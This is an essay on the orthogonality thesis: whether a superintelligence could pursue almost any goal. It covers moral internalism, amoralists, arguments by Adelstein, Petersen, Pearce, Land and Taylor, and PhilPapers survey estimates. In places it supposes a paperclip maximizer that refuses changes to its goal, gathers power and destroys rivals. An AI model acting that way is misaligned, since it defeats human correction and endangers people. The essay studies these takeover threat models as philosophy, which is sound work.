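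| Internalism about all agents | 4 | It cares a little, and wants paperclips more |

Most moral realists need not reject the orthogonality thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink as realists who are also externalists. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, but that exhaustion or severe depression can prevent them from doing so. Michael Smith is a realist and an internalist, but he limits his internalism to practically rational people.

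The philosopher J. L. Mackie found the third and fourth premises in their strongest form in Plato. On Mackie's reading, anyone who comes to know the Form of the Good will pursue it, whatever their other inclinations, and this is why Plato would trust philosopher-kings with unchecked power. In the argument against orthogonality, a superintelligence would be a philosopher-king of this sort. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate people in this way, that nothing does, and that ordinary moral claims are therefore false. Realists usually answer that moral facts don't have to motivate everyone who knows them, since someone can see what is right and still be too weak-willed to do it.

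### How far internalism reaches

Smith's main argument for internalism starts from an ordinary change of mind. Suppose Jones protests outside an abortion clinic because she thinks abortion is wrong, and Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. We expect Jones to stop protesting. Smith thinks the best explanation is that motivation comes with the judgment itself. The externalist Sigrun Svavarsdottir thinks Jones wanted to be moral all along, and that this desire combines with her new judgment to produce a new desire. Smith objects that good people care directly about justice and their families, and he calls caring only about doing right a "fetish". Externalists reply that a person can care about both.

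Whoever is right, the example is about a human being with decent motives. Smith himself claims only that motivation follows judgment in a "good and strong-willed person". Internalists have had to add limits like this to allow for depression and weakness of will, and the result is a family of views:

- *Unconditional internalism*: anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
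- *Conditional internalism*: this holds only for agents who meet some further condition. For Smith the condition is being practically rational, and for others it is being psychologically normal or morally perceptive.
- *Deferred internalism*: a judgment can fail to motivate if suitably related judgments do motivate. This allows for an aid worker who, after twenty years, still thinks she ought to help the poor but no longer feels any pull to do so.
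- *Universalist moral internalism*: by the very definition of rightness, knowing what is right motivates any being that understands it. The name is Yudkowsky's, since he knew of no standard one.

Conditional internalism does very little to support the argument. *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* describes Smith as holding that whether an act is right depends only on the circumstances, so it would be as wrong for a machine to kill people as for anyone else. If a paperclip maximizer judged that killing was wrong but was not motivated by that judgment, Smith could call it practically irrational. But this is rationality in the thick sense, which the machine could lack while still planning superbly. The philosopher Adina Roskies adds that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, Smith's claim is true by definition. In that case, it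 doesn't help us predict what a machine will do.

Universalist internalism is the view that conflicts with the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky lists several responses open to someone who holds it. They could look for a hidden flaw in the reasoning about the paperclip maximizer, or argue that the maximizer would have to be worse than other agents at something practical. They could refuse to call it intelligent, or deny that it truly understands rightness. They could also conclude that nothing is right, since nothing motivates every mind, or give up universalist internalism. Only a hidden flaw or a practical handicap would change what the machine does.

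Yudkowsky says he knows of nobody familiar with the advanced arguments who still defends universalist internalism. He is a partisan in this debate, and his claim depends on who counts as familiar with those arguments.

### The amoralist

The standard test case for internalism is the amoralist, someone who makes moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005), a blog post, quotes Brink's claim that we can imagine a person who regards certain demands as truly moral, not merely as what society calls moral, and who "yet remains unmoved". If such a person is possible, moral judgment doesn't motivate everyone. Brink uses human psychology to explain why it usually does. If sympathy runs as deep in people as Hume thought, nearly everyone will have some desire to do what morality requires. A paperclip maximizer has no sympathy, so on Brink's account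 its moral knowledge would not motivate it.

Brink also thinks that the burden of proof is on the internalist. *Moral Judgments, Normative Reasons, and the Motivation of the Practically Rational* reports his view that a practically rational amoralist looks coherent, so we should think one possible until someone gives a convincing argument against it. This is a fair starting point, but apparent coherence is weak evidence of possibility, because people can also seem to imagine impossible things, such as a largest prime number.

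Internalists reply that the apparent amoralist isn't really making moral judgments. A criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong. Dung points out that this reply offers little comfort, because internalists can admit that someone might be a professor of moral philosophy, give excellent ethical advice and have no motivation to follow it. They deny only that this person's judgments are genuine, and they do so because the motivation is missing, not because the person lacks intelligence. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, even an unconditional internalist could conclude only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

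Dung's point reveals a problem, because "know" may mean different things in the second and third premises. In an undemanding sense, an agent knows the moral facts if it can tell which acts are wrong, explain why, and judge new cases correctly. A superintelligence could probably do all that, but so could an amoralist. In a more demanding sense, nobody knows that cruelty is wrong unless they have some motivation to avoid it. That makes the third premise true by definition, but intelligence then no longer guarantees the second. As with McDowell's view, a critic must then show that lacking this knowledge makes an agent worse at planning.

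There may be real amoralists. Roskies argued in 2003 that people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, towards the front of the brain, are a "walking counterexample" to internalism. They score normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral judgments match other people's. But they have trouble acting on those judgments, and their skin doesn't show the usual electrical response to emotionally charged material. Critics have replied that these patients lack moral concepts, use moral words only as the criminal does, or feel some motivation after all.

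If the patients do feel some motivation, the counterexample fails. The other replies save internalism but also help the defender of orthogonality, since they describe people of normal intelligence who make no genuine moral judgments. None of this shows what happens far above human intelligence, and the next argument depends on that.

### Could a superintelligence miss the moral facts?

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks that people in effective altruism accept the thesis too readily. Adelstein (2023) argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* that an AI able to outwit humanity would be good at reasoning in general, and so would get moral questions right too. He considers skill at choosing means only one part of rationality, and sees no more reason to expect an AI with only that skill than one that reasons well about everything except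 black holes.

Adelstein doesn't think that being able to easily imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer proves much. We can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which he rejects, and a few clever creationists do exist. But we wouldn't expect an AI vastly smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann to be a creationist, because the abilities that made it so smart would also lead it to the truth about evolution.

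Adelstein also rejects the idea that moral facts are too strange for an AI to discover. We can't see or weigh them, but the same is true of mathematical facts and facts about what is possible. An AI that took over the world would surely know calculus, and it would know that there can't be a married bachelor. If it can learn facts like these, he argues, it can learn moral ones.

On motivation, he relies on Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He says a fully rational person would drop that indifference, and a fully rational AI would likewise see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. He thinks the probability that moral realism is true is about 85%, and that the orthogonality thesis is true, near 50%.

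This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the thesis needs no argument. But the comparison with creationism supports the second premise much better than the third. A creationist has false beliefs about the world and will wrongly predict, for example, which fossils lie in which rocks. Those errors give any agent that needs accurate predictions a reason to change its mind. A maximizer that is indifferent to suffering needn't get anything wrong, even about how much pain a plan will cause.

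Mathematical mistakes also tend to show up in practice, as when an engineer miscalculates and a bridge falls down, but moral mistakes might not. If moral facts are natural facts, an AI studying people may well learn them. But Railton and Boyd, who hold this view, are externalists, so they think an agent can recognize a moral fact without being motivated to act on it. If moral facts aren't part of the natural world, the AI may have to find them by reflection alone. Another moral realist, replying to Adelstein online, argues that many different sets of beliefs are fully coherent, so a thinker who starts with strange values may reason its way to one of them and never reach the true one. Adelstein answers that reasoning can also let us grasp new truths. He may be right about human beings, but he needs this to be true of every sufficiently intelligent mind.

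The Tuesday example doesn't fill the gap in the third premise. Parfit's man has no false beliefs, so if he is irrational, someone can know everything relevant and still be irrational in this way. Adelstein can say that a superintelligence would be rational in Parfit's sense as well as clever, but that is the point in dispute.

Adelstein also cites human history. People evolved to reproduce, but they used their intelligence to work out that other things matter. Dung, setting out the case he opposes, repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg was a striking exception. This is some evidence that intelligence and decency go together in people. But people start with sympathy, which reflection can extend, so their history is much weaker evidence about a mind that starts without sympathy.

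Adelstein agreed with a reader who suggested that the real issue was how probable such an agent is, not whether one is possible, so his argument is mostly about the likelihood claim. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* draws the same distinction, arguing that people could in principle build a machine that demonstrates the thesis, but that some combinations of goal and intelligence are much easier to build than others.

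In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, but only once they're "aligned, coherent, and well-tested." Someone sure that intelligence alone would produce good goals would have less need for that condition.

### Working out what the goal means

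Intelligence might also lead to good behaviour without the discovery of moral facts. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider an AI that treats people well because it benefits from doing so, one with a lasting benevolent disposition, and one that comes to value human welfare for its own sake. They think each is either not enough or unlikely unless someone designs for it. An agent also has to work out what its own goal is, and Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks the reasoning this takes may be ethical reasoning.

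Programmers can't fully specify a complex goal. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that snap when used. The AI will have to learn such details, but it is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. If the AI corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

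His solution is coherence. An agent can make its goals, plans and beliefs fit together without having coherence as its goal. If its instructions both require and forbid clips under 20 nanometres, it has to resolve the conflict somehow, and if it learns that a material doesn't exist, it has to stop planning to make clips from it. Petersen then tries to get from coherence to ethics:

1. A coherent agent's plans have to fit with what its future selves will want. Parfit's Tuesday man fails here.
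2. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between an AI's future self and a separate descendant that carries on its goal.
3. The same chain of purposes runs backwards to the AI's human designers. To learn its own goal, the AI will ask why they wanted paperclips, and will conclude that it should make useful ones.
4. The designer may be a mad scientist who wants revenge on the owner of an office supply store. But her purposes are connected with other people's, and while goals are still unsettled there is no clear boundary between one chain and another. So the AI ends up looking for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks that doing this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

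Petersen warns that the argument depends on several claims that are each plausible but less likely to all be true. He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. For comparison, six independent claims that are each 80% likely have about a 26% chance of all being true.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the designers' purposes to the AI's own. A woman may fully understand why her parents had her to run the family farm, and still become a dentist without being incoherent. An AI would have to ask what its designers meant only if they had built it to care about the answer. If it were unsure whether staples count as paperclips, it could instead choose whichever definition was easiest to satisfy.

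The blurred line between self and others also gives Petersen's argument less support than he hopes. Parfit used a similar idea to persuade people who care specially about their own futures that the difference between themselves and others isn't so deep. A paperclip maximizer has no such concern for itself to extend to others.

Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover an agent whose goal is simple and already fixed. If an exact physical specification of a paperclip were enough to get a superintelligence started, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to think that such a specification may not be enough, perhaps because a goal partly consists of the possible means to it, so that any superintelligence would have a complex goal. He only suggests this, and the simple paperclip agent of decision theory is evidence against it, because that agent can consider arbitrarily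 complicated means while its goal remains the number of paperclips.

### Feeling what others feel

The philosopher David Pearce argues that a paperclip maximizer doesn't know what suffering is like. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, Pearce (2019) distinguishes knowing a mind's formal properties from knowing how things feel to it. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see another person touched. Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum superintelligence" that has a perfected form of this ability and understands your feelings better than you do. It would feel your pain as its own, so it couldn't wantonly hurt you.

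Pearce answers the objection that a sociopath can know his victims suffer and not care by arguing that the sociopath's knowledge is incomplete. He thinks most of us have a milder form of the same defect, because each of us sees the world as if we were at its centre. On this view, indifference to others is partly a failure to grasp an objective fact. Pearce is using the demanding sense of "know" because he thinks a mind can't fully represent agony unless something in it hurts.

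G. Gordon Worley III objected, in a comment on Pearce's text, that Pearce's argument assumes a superintelligence would understand others as people do, by using the same processes with which it models itself. An AI might instead predict how people in pain behave without feeling pain itself. Critics in another online discussion argued that if nobody can fully understand happiness without wanting to promote it, then perhaps nobody can fully understand a love of paperclips without wanting to make them. Pearce replied that he had seen no convincing evidence that such an alien kind of value could exist, and that without pleasure and pain nothing could matter at all. He may be right that paperclips don't matter, but that wouldn't stop a machine from making them.

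Even an agent that felt our pain might want paperclips more than it wanted the pain to stop, just as people put up with their own pain for the sake of other things.

Pearce finds it unclear how even the benevolent superintelligence he describes could want human beings around in their present form. He suggests that it might turn a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel".

Pearce does not apply his argument to machines without feelings, so it does not cover a paperclip maximizer of that kind. He writes that such a machine "can't know or care", and that it might convert the world into bliss or misery without any insight into what it was doing. A reply to Worley on the same page accepts that an AI of this kind could take over the world, and adds only that it could never explore the varieties of conscious experience.

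Adelstein suggests that an AI without feelings might want to try pleasure for the same reason that we would want to try an unfamiliar experience if many aliens told us it was supremely good. But people would try it out of curiosity and a wish for good experiences, whereas a paperclip maximizer would first predict how many paperclips it would make afterwards. If it expected pleasure to change its goal, it would refuse for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people.

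## How many philosophers accept the claim

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy research, has polled professional philosophers twice, with 30 questions in 2009 and 100 in 2020. None of the questions was about whether a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Anyone who claims that analytic philosophers largely accept the orthogonality thesis must therefore infer it from philosophers' answers to related questions or from their published work.

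### The 66% estimate

*How many philosophers accept the orthogonality thesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws such an inference from the 2009 answers. Its author reasons that moral realists expect any sufficiently intelligent agent to discover the moral truth, and that motivational internalists expect any agent that discovers it to want to act on it. Someone who holds both views should therefore expect all sufficiently intelligent agents to end up with the same motivations. The author calls this the "heterogonality thesis" and treats it as the denial of orthogonality.

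The author wrote a script that downloaded the answers of everyone who had made theirs public. It used three questions: realism or anti-realism, internalism or externalism, and cognitivism or non-cognitivism. (Cognitivists think that moral judgments can be true or false.) The script excluded anyone who gave another answer to any of these, such as "undecided". It counted the rest as accepting the orthogonality thesis unless they had chosen all three of realism, cognitivism and internalism. By this rule, 66% accepted it.

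The script's arithmetic looks right. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 56% of the 931 philosophers in the main group leaned towards realism and 28% towards anti-realism, while 35% leaned towards internalism and 30% towards externalism. Among those who leaned one way or the other on each question, 67% were realists and 54% were internalists. If the two views were unrelated, 36% would hold both and 64% would not, which is close to the script's figure.

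The sample may not be representative, because people who publish their answers may differ from people who don't, and the script doesn't separate professors from the graduate students who also took the survey. In the main group, 35% took neither side on motivation, so the rule excludes at least a third of philosophers from the count.

Commenters on the post mostly attacked the rule itself:

- An objective morality might exist without every powerful mind discovering or believing it.
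- Philosophers don't always hold consistent views, so some may accept both premises and reject what follows from them.
- Many of them probably had human beings in mind when they answered the question about motivation. One commenter thought internalism almost universally true of humans, had some sympathy for realism, and still accepted the orthogonality thesis for AI.
- Someone can reject the thesis without being a moral realist. A commenter's example was the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that the drives any advanced intelligence needs, such as self-preservation, are the only real purposes.

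The author called the objections in the second, third and fourth points "correct and important" and said the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Even that range may be too narrow, because a philosopher could consistently reject both Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the heterogonality thesis. Bostrom's thesis would be false if intelligent agents could have only half of all possible goals, but under the heterogonality thesis they could have only one set of goals.

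### The same inference from the 2020 answers

In 2020, PhilPapers invited a broader group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 completed the survey. About 80% of them described their tradition as analytic. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism, 62% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% towards anti-realism. Of the 1,429 who answered the question on moral motivation, 41% leaned towards internalism and 39% towards externalism.

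Given only these totals, the share who hold both realism and internalism could be anywhere from 3% to 41%. It must be at least 3% because 62 and 41 add up to 103, and it would be 41% if every internalist were also a realist. If the two views were unrelated, it would be 62% of 41%, or about 25%.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* narrows this range by listing the motivation question's strongest correlations with the other main questions. The strongest was only 0.22, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The correlation between internalism and realism can't have been stronger than that in either direction, which rules out the extreme cases.

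| How realism and internalism are related | Share holding both |
|---|---|
| They overlap as little as possible | 3% |
| Correlation of −0.22 | 20% |
| Unrelated | 25% |
| Correlation of +0.22 | 31% |
| Every internalist is a realist | 41% |

The figures for the two correlations are rough because PhilPapers calculates correlations from how firmly people accept a view, and not everyone answered both questions. But the true share was probably between a fifth and a third.

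It was probably in the lower part of that range. In 2009, realists tended to be *externalists*, with a correlation of 0.19 in PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*. *Motivational Internalism and Folk Intuitions* suggests a reason. Non-cognitivists build their theories around the practical effect of moral judgments, so they have difficulty accounting for someone who makes such a judgment and doesn't care. Realists treat moral judgments as beliefs about facts that exist independently of our concerns, and it is unclear why those beliefs should motivate everyone. So the argument that a superintelligence would discover morality and act on it needs both realism and internalism, which tend to appeal to different people.

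Anti-realists and externalists each reject a premise of the argument. If these two views were unrelated, about 55% of philosophers would hold at least one of them, about 25% would be both realists and internalists, and the remaining 20% would fit neither group. Applying the LessWrong post's rule to the 2020 totals gives 64%, nearly the same as before, but that majority is partly due to dropping the people who didn't take a side.

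On the question about motivation, 12% of those who answered were undecided and 6% thought the question too unclear. Another 356 of the 1,785 philosophers surveyed skipped it or said they didn't know enough about the issue. The orthogonality debate depends heavily on this question, and a large minority of professional philosophers have no settled view on it.

Opinion on motivation has moved slightly in the thesis's favour. In departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, support for internalism fell from 35% to 30%, while support for externalism rose from 30% to 33%. The philosophers who answered both surveys were evenly split each time, so the change seems to have come from new people joining the sample rather than from anyone being persuaded.

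### Why the overlap doesn't measure denial

Some realist internalists accept the orthogonality thesis, but the LessWrong rule would count them as deniers because PhilPapers offered "internalism" as a single option. Michael Smith would count as a denier even though he limits his internalism to practically rational people. So would someone who thinks moral knowledge always motivates a little but can be outweighed by a stronger desire for paperclips.

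The rule also misses people who reject the thesis for other reasons. Someone who shares Christine Korsgaard's view that morality follows from what it takes to be an agent might call themselves an anti-realist, and would then be counted as accepting the thesis. On a more detailed question about the nature of morality, 21% of the philosophers who answered chose constructivism, which includes Korsgaard's view. But some constructivists, such as Sharon Street, think a coherent agent could have reason to do terrible things, so we can't tell from this figure how many philosophers deny the thesis.

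Others might doubt the thesis because of their views about minds. A follower of Donald Davidson could say that we can't attribute goals to a creature that shares almost none of our values. Someone else could think that only certain goals would remain stable in a mind that can revise itself. Neither view requires a position on moral realism or moral motivation.

In 2020, 67% of those who answered said there is no understanding in the "Chinese room", John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. A philosopher who agrees may also doubt that any computer could truly understand the world. But Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction and planning, so this philosopher could still accept that a machine might have that skill and use it only to make paperclips.

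These answers concern only the possibility claim, so they don't show what philosophers think of the buildability claim, the strong form or the likelihood claim.

### Are moral rationalists nearly extinct?

An informal argument for a consensus is that hardly any philosophers are still moral rationalists, who think that reason itself requires every agent to be moral. PhilPapers asked a question in 2020 that comes close to testing this. Of the 888 philosophers who answered it, 39% favoured an Aristotelian account of practical reason, 31% a Humean one and 19% a Kantian one. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

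Nearly one philosopher in five favors the Kantian view, the one most closely associated with moral rationalism. Humeans, whose view fits the paperclip maximizer most easily, are a minority. About half of respondents chose only the Aristotelian or only the Kantian option, so many philosophers seem to think that reason can guide our choice of goals more than Hume allowed.

PhilPapers required only a sixth of participants to answer this question, and most of the 888 who answered did so by choice. That could have distorted the result, but the results among those required to answer are similar and rank the three views in the same order. In 2009, the organisers also asked philosophers to guess how their colleagues had answered, and the guesses were quite inaccurate, so casual impressions about which views have died out deserve little weight.

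These figures still don't show that many philosophers reject the thesis, because neither Kantians nor Aristotelians have to deny that a paperclip maximizer is possible. Chalmers pointed out that a machine might be very intelligent without being rational in the Kantian sense. Aristotelians usually judge actions by what makes for a good human life, and it isn't obvious that this standard would apply to a paperclip maximizer, let alone that the machine would follow it.

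The numbers show that not all philosophers are Humeans. If most of them accept the orthogonality thesis, many must do so while rejecting Hume's account of practical reason.

### What philosophers have published

Published work provides more direct evidence because it addresses the thesis itself. Bostrom defends it, and Dung argues against the view that a superintelligence would have to be moral. Chalmers leans towards the Humean view, and even Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for intelligence in the narrow sense. Petersen argues that superintelligences might automatically be ethical, but thinks it more likely that they wouldn't be.

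Totschnig opposes the thesis more clearly. Adelstein and Railton have also raised doubts, but mostly about which agents are likely. So philosophers dispute the thesis in print, but several of the critics are actually disputing a claim about "intelligence" in a broader sense, or the claim that dangerous agents are likely.

Recent papers don't always rely on Bostrom's full claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* states only the weaker thesis that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. Counting every paper that mentions orthogonality with approval would therefore exaggerate support for Bostrom's version.

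Philosophers who write about AI risk are also not a random sample of the profession, since those who find the paperclip maximizer absurd may be less likely to work on the subject than those who find it alarming. In the 2020 survey, specialists in decision theory were more likely than others to hold a Humean view of practical reason (correlation 0.21), as were specialists in the philosophy of cognitive science (0.14). These correlations are modest, but they mean that philosophers in the fields closest to AI are somewhat more sympathetic to the thesis's assumptions than philosophers in general.

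Selection can also have the opposite effect and make the thesis look less widely accepted than it is. Armstrong remarked that anti-realists may find the thesis too obvious to need a defence, and people rarely write papers defending what they find obvious. About a quarter of philosophers are anti-realists. If many of them think this way, the published debate underrepresents the people who accept the thesis most readily and overrepresents moral realists who object to it.

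Work unrelated to AI avoids part of this problem. Rawls's grass counter, Parfit's Tuesday man, Gibbard's coherent Caligula and Brink's amoralist all come from debates about reasons and morality, and none of the four philosophers needed these characters to support a claim about machines. They disagreed about a great deal, but each treated a capable reasoner with a strange or horrible attitude as someone we can coherently describe.

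This is probably the best evidence that philosophers find the basic idea acceptable, but it is limited. Philosophers who thought such characters impossible had less reason to write about them, and Anscombe doubted that we could understand a man who said he simply wanted a saucer of mud. The characters are also human, or about as intelligent as humans, so someone could accept that they are all possible and still think that a far more intelligent mind would have to be different.

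### The reasons behind acceptance

None of the views that would lead philosophers to accept the thesis has majority support. Externalism has 39%, Humean views of practical reason have 31%, and anti-realism has 26%. These figures can't simply be added, partly because philosophers often hold more than one of these views. In 2020, realists were much less likely than others to be Humeans about practical reason, with a correlation of −0.4.

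The most widely available reason to accept the claim is that being good at achieving goals is different from having reasonable goals, a distinction that doesn't depend on any of these theories. A Kantian, an Aristotelian and a moral realist can all say that the paperclip maximizer is wrong to want what it wants, and even irrational, while agreeing that it could predict and plan extremely well.

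## Why people still argue about it online

Online arguments about the orthogonality thesis are often about what people infer from it. In the essay on two and a half orthogonality theses mentioned earlier, posted on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, the pseudonymous writer Arepo accuses people who worry about AI of using a "motte and bailey" argument. In this kind of argument, someone makes an ambitious claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the ambitious one once the critic has left.

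The modest claim here is the possibility claim, and the ambitious one is the likelihood claim. Arepo adds an even more ambitious claim, that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so you can't infer anything about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. The thesis's name encourages this reading, because many people with statistical training take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". If goals were independent of intelligence and nearly all goals were bad for humans, a superintelligence would almost certainly be dangerous. But Bostrom's arguments don't establish independence, and he thought some goals would be easier to give an AI than others.

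Arepo ran two small polls to find out how common the confusion is. In one, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers that described the thesis as a claim only about what is possible. Some people in the first poll may have taken "no relationship" to mean "no strict logical connection", and an early comment probably influenced the second. Arepo guesses that between 20% and 80% of the people in effective altruism who know the thesis misread it, a range too wide to establish how common the misreading is.

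A paper on preparing food supplies for catastrophes cites Bostrom for the claim that a superintelligence's goals would be "essentially arbitrary". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, rejects what he calls the "practical version" of the thesis because anyone who accepts it can't see education as a way to make people morally better. He is disputing something like the claim that goals are independent of intelligence. Education could morally improve nearly everyone even if some possible mind learned everything and still wanted only paperclips.

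The commenters on Arepo's essay disagreed about whether serious writers make this mistake. One quoted Yudkowsky's argument that orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of very rapid progress make unfriendly AI a critical problem. The commenter objected that people could in principle give cars any goals too, and that this tells us almost nothing about the goals cars will have. Another replied that Yudkowsky immediately gives further reasons to think the problem is hard. A third thought that orthogonality and instrumental convergence do make AI dangerous by default, in the sense that an AI with a random goal would probably be dangerous, which may be true, but developers don't pick goals at random.

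Arepo is right that the likelihood claim doesn't follow from the possibility claim, and the people who replied mostly concede this. Their replies show that informed defenders have other premises, so the complaint applies mainly to people who treat the thesis as the whole argument.

Arepo (2026) has since criticized one of those other premises in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo groups instrumental convergence with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, which have rarely come true, and suspects that nobody can define it well enough for it to predict anything. Arepo disclaims expertise and calls the essay a work in progress. The poor record of such predictions is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that this one is false. The criticism also doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis. If machines with strange goals didn't tend to seek power, those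 goals would be less dangerous but just as possible.

### Land and the will to think

Some disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on definitions. The philosopher Nick Land holds that the only real purposes are those useful to any agent, such as survival, resources and greater intelligence. A defender of orthogonality would say that a paperclip maximizer wants these things as means to making paperclips. Land thinks that powerful agents come to want them as ends, and that any further goal behind them is a fantasy.

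Land argues that an agent has to be driven to think. If another drive could always overrule that one, the agent would never become very intelligent, so a superintelligence couldn't be controlled by a goal like making paperclips. He also cites biology. Large, independent brains appeared only in the last few million years, which suggests to him that minds that stay directed at survival and reproduction were very hard to evolve.

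A good reply is that an agent needs a strong drive to think, but thinking doesn't have to be its final goal. Nearly everyone with ambitious plans wants money, and we don't conclude that nobody wants anything else. A paperclip maximizer could spend billions of years improving its mind and gathering resources, and start bending wire only when further improvement would no longer help. A competent maximizer would do this if waiting led to more paperclips, though one reader sympathetic to Land treats it as an edge case. Until it started making paperclips, the maximizer might look exactly like an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake.

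The biological evidence has a more ordinary explanation. Brains use a lot of energy, and a large one may be useful enough to justify that energy only in a species whose members learn from each other.

Land's view offers little comfort to people who fear AI, because a machine devoted to its own intelligence might have no use for human beings. Land welcomes such a machine, while many of his critics think the universe it would create could be worthless. They disagree about what is good, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

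### Would competition remove pointless goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, develops Land's idea more cautiously. The writer accepts that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect a mind able to examine and improve itself to stay devoted to such a simple goal.

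Part of the argument is about how hard it would be for an agent to keep maximizing paperclips. As its understanding of physics improves, the agent has to keep translating between its latest theory and the human idea of a paperclip. It has to keep paperclips as its final goal even after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in training. It also has to refuse changes that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. An agent that simply valued intelligence would avoid many of these difficulties.

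If many agents compete for a long time, those that need fewer resources should win, so lumpenspace expects the survivors to be the ones that pursue intelligence most directly.

If pursuing paperclips slows an agent's growth only slightly, it would take a long time to fall far behind a rival that values intelligence. Suppose the rival grows by 10% a year and the paperclip agent by 9.9%. If they start out equal, the rival is about two and a half times as large after a thousand years. If the paperclip agent starts out ten times as large, the rival needs about 2,500 years to catch up, and the paperclip agent could use that time to destroy it.

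lumpenspace considers the crux to be the objection that a single agent might win early and then prevent further competition. The post answers that holding on to power forever would be very hard, because the agent would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its descendants. That seems right, but it only shows that the agent would have to stay intelligent, which a paperclip maximizer would want to do anyway.

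Competition may not favour intelligence. One commenter observed that ants are enormously successful, and suggested that huge numbers of simple programs that copy themselves using few resources might beat a few highly intelligent ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a fair answer about ants, but it's less convincing about programs that could copy useful tricks from each other in seconds.

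lumpenspace also cites human history as evidence that intelligence transforms the goals it serves. People evolved to seek status and explore the next valley, and ended up building rockets, studying category theory and, in some cases, ruining their lives over chess. Other examples include monasteries and concern for animals. Because these pursuits are so varied, they are evidence that goals drift in creatures like us, who began with many competing drives, but not that those goals converge.

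Another critic replied that even the strong form of the thesis is about designing a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, not about which goals would emerge from competition, where some would obviously emerge more often than others. This answers the argument about competition but not the one about the effort of translation. When Yudkowsky says that an agent can be as good at pursuing a goal as the goal's difficulty allows, he counts only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve it in the outside world. If an agent had special trouble staying devoted to paperclips, that would therefore count against the strong form. But nobody has shown that the trouble would be more than slight, and an agent devoted to human welfare would have at least as much translating to do.

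The post lists results that would count against its view. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes. Another would be that agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that seek intelligence.

### Taylor's middle position

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* rejects both Land's view and the strong form of orthogonality. On Bostrom's graph, goals would be at right angles to intelligence if the two were independent. The line would be diagonal if all goals converged on a single point as intelligence increased, as Land seems to think. Taylor thinks the line is oblique, meaning that becoming more intelligent changes what agents want without leading them all to want the same thing. In her view, minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that don't change.

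She gives the strong form a more exact meaning by measuring the length of computer programs:

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c$$

According to the formula, the shortest program for an agent is about as long as the shortest program for its intelligence plus the shortest program for its goal, and the difference is never more than a constant number of bits. Taylor objects that some goals can reuse ideas that a mind already contains, which makes the whole program shorter. If programs become half as probable with each extra bit, a goal that saves 20 bits is about a million times as probable as one that saves none. This is a good objection to the formula, but it doesn't establish which goals benefit, because a mind that can deal with people will already have the ideas of both a paperclip and a person.

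Several of her other arguments concern how agents change as they become more capable. No limited machine can follow the rules of ideal decision theory in a complicated world. Weak agents therefore have inconsistent preferences, and stronger ones have to become more consistent or let others exploit them. People also tend to revise their values when they notice that they have treated two similar cases differently. She also finds no satisfying way, including de Blanc's, to translate a goal into the terms of a better theory of the world. She thinks paperclips matter most to minds of roughly human intelligence and become a less natural category as intelligence rises above that level.

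The best reply distinguishes the form of preferences from their content. Greater intelligence may push an agent towards consistency, but a perfectly consistent agent can want either paperclips or staples. Taylor makes a similar point against Land when she says that ideal decision theory leaves the utility function open. Her argument about consistency is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks a very stupid agent could have perfectly coherent goals, but the paperclip maximizer is very intelligent. Her doubts about translation are a more serious problem for the paperclip maximizer because they concern the content of its goal.

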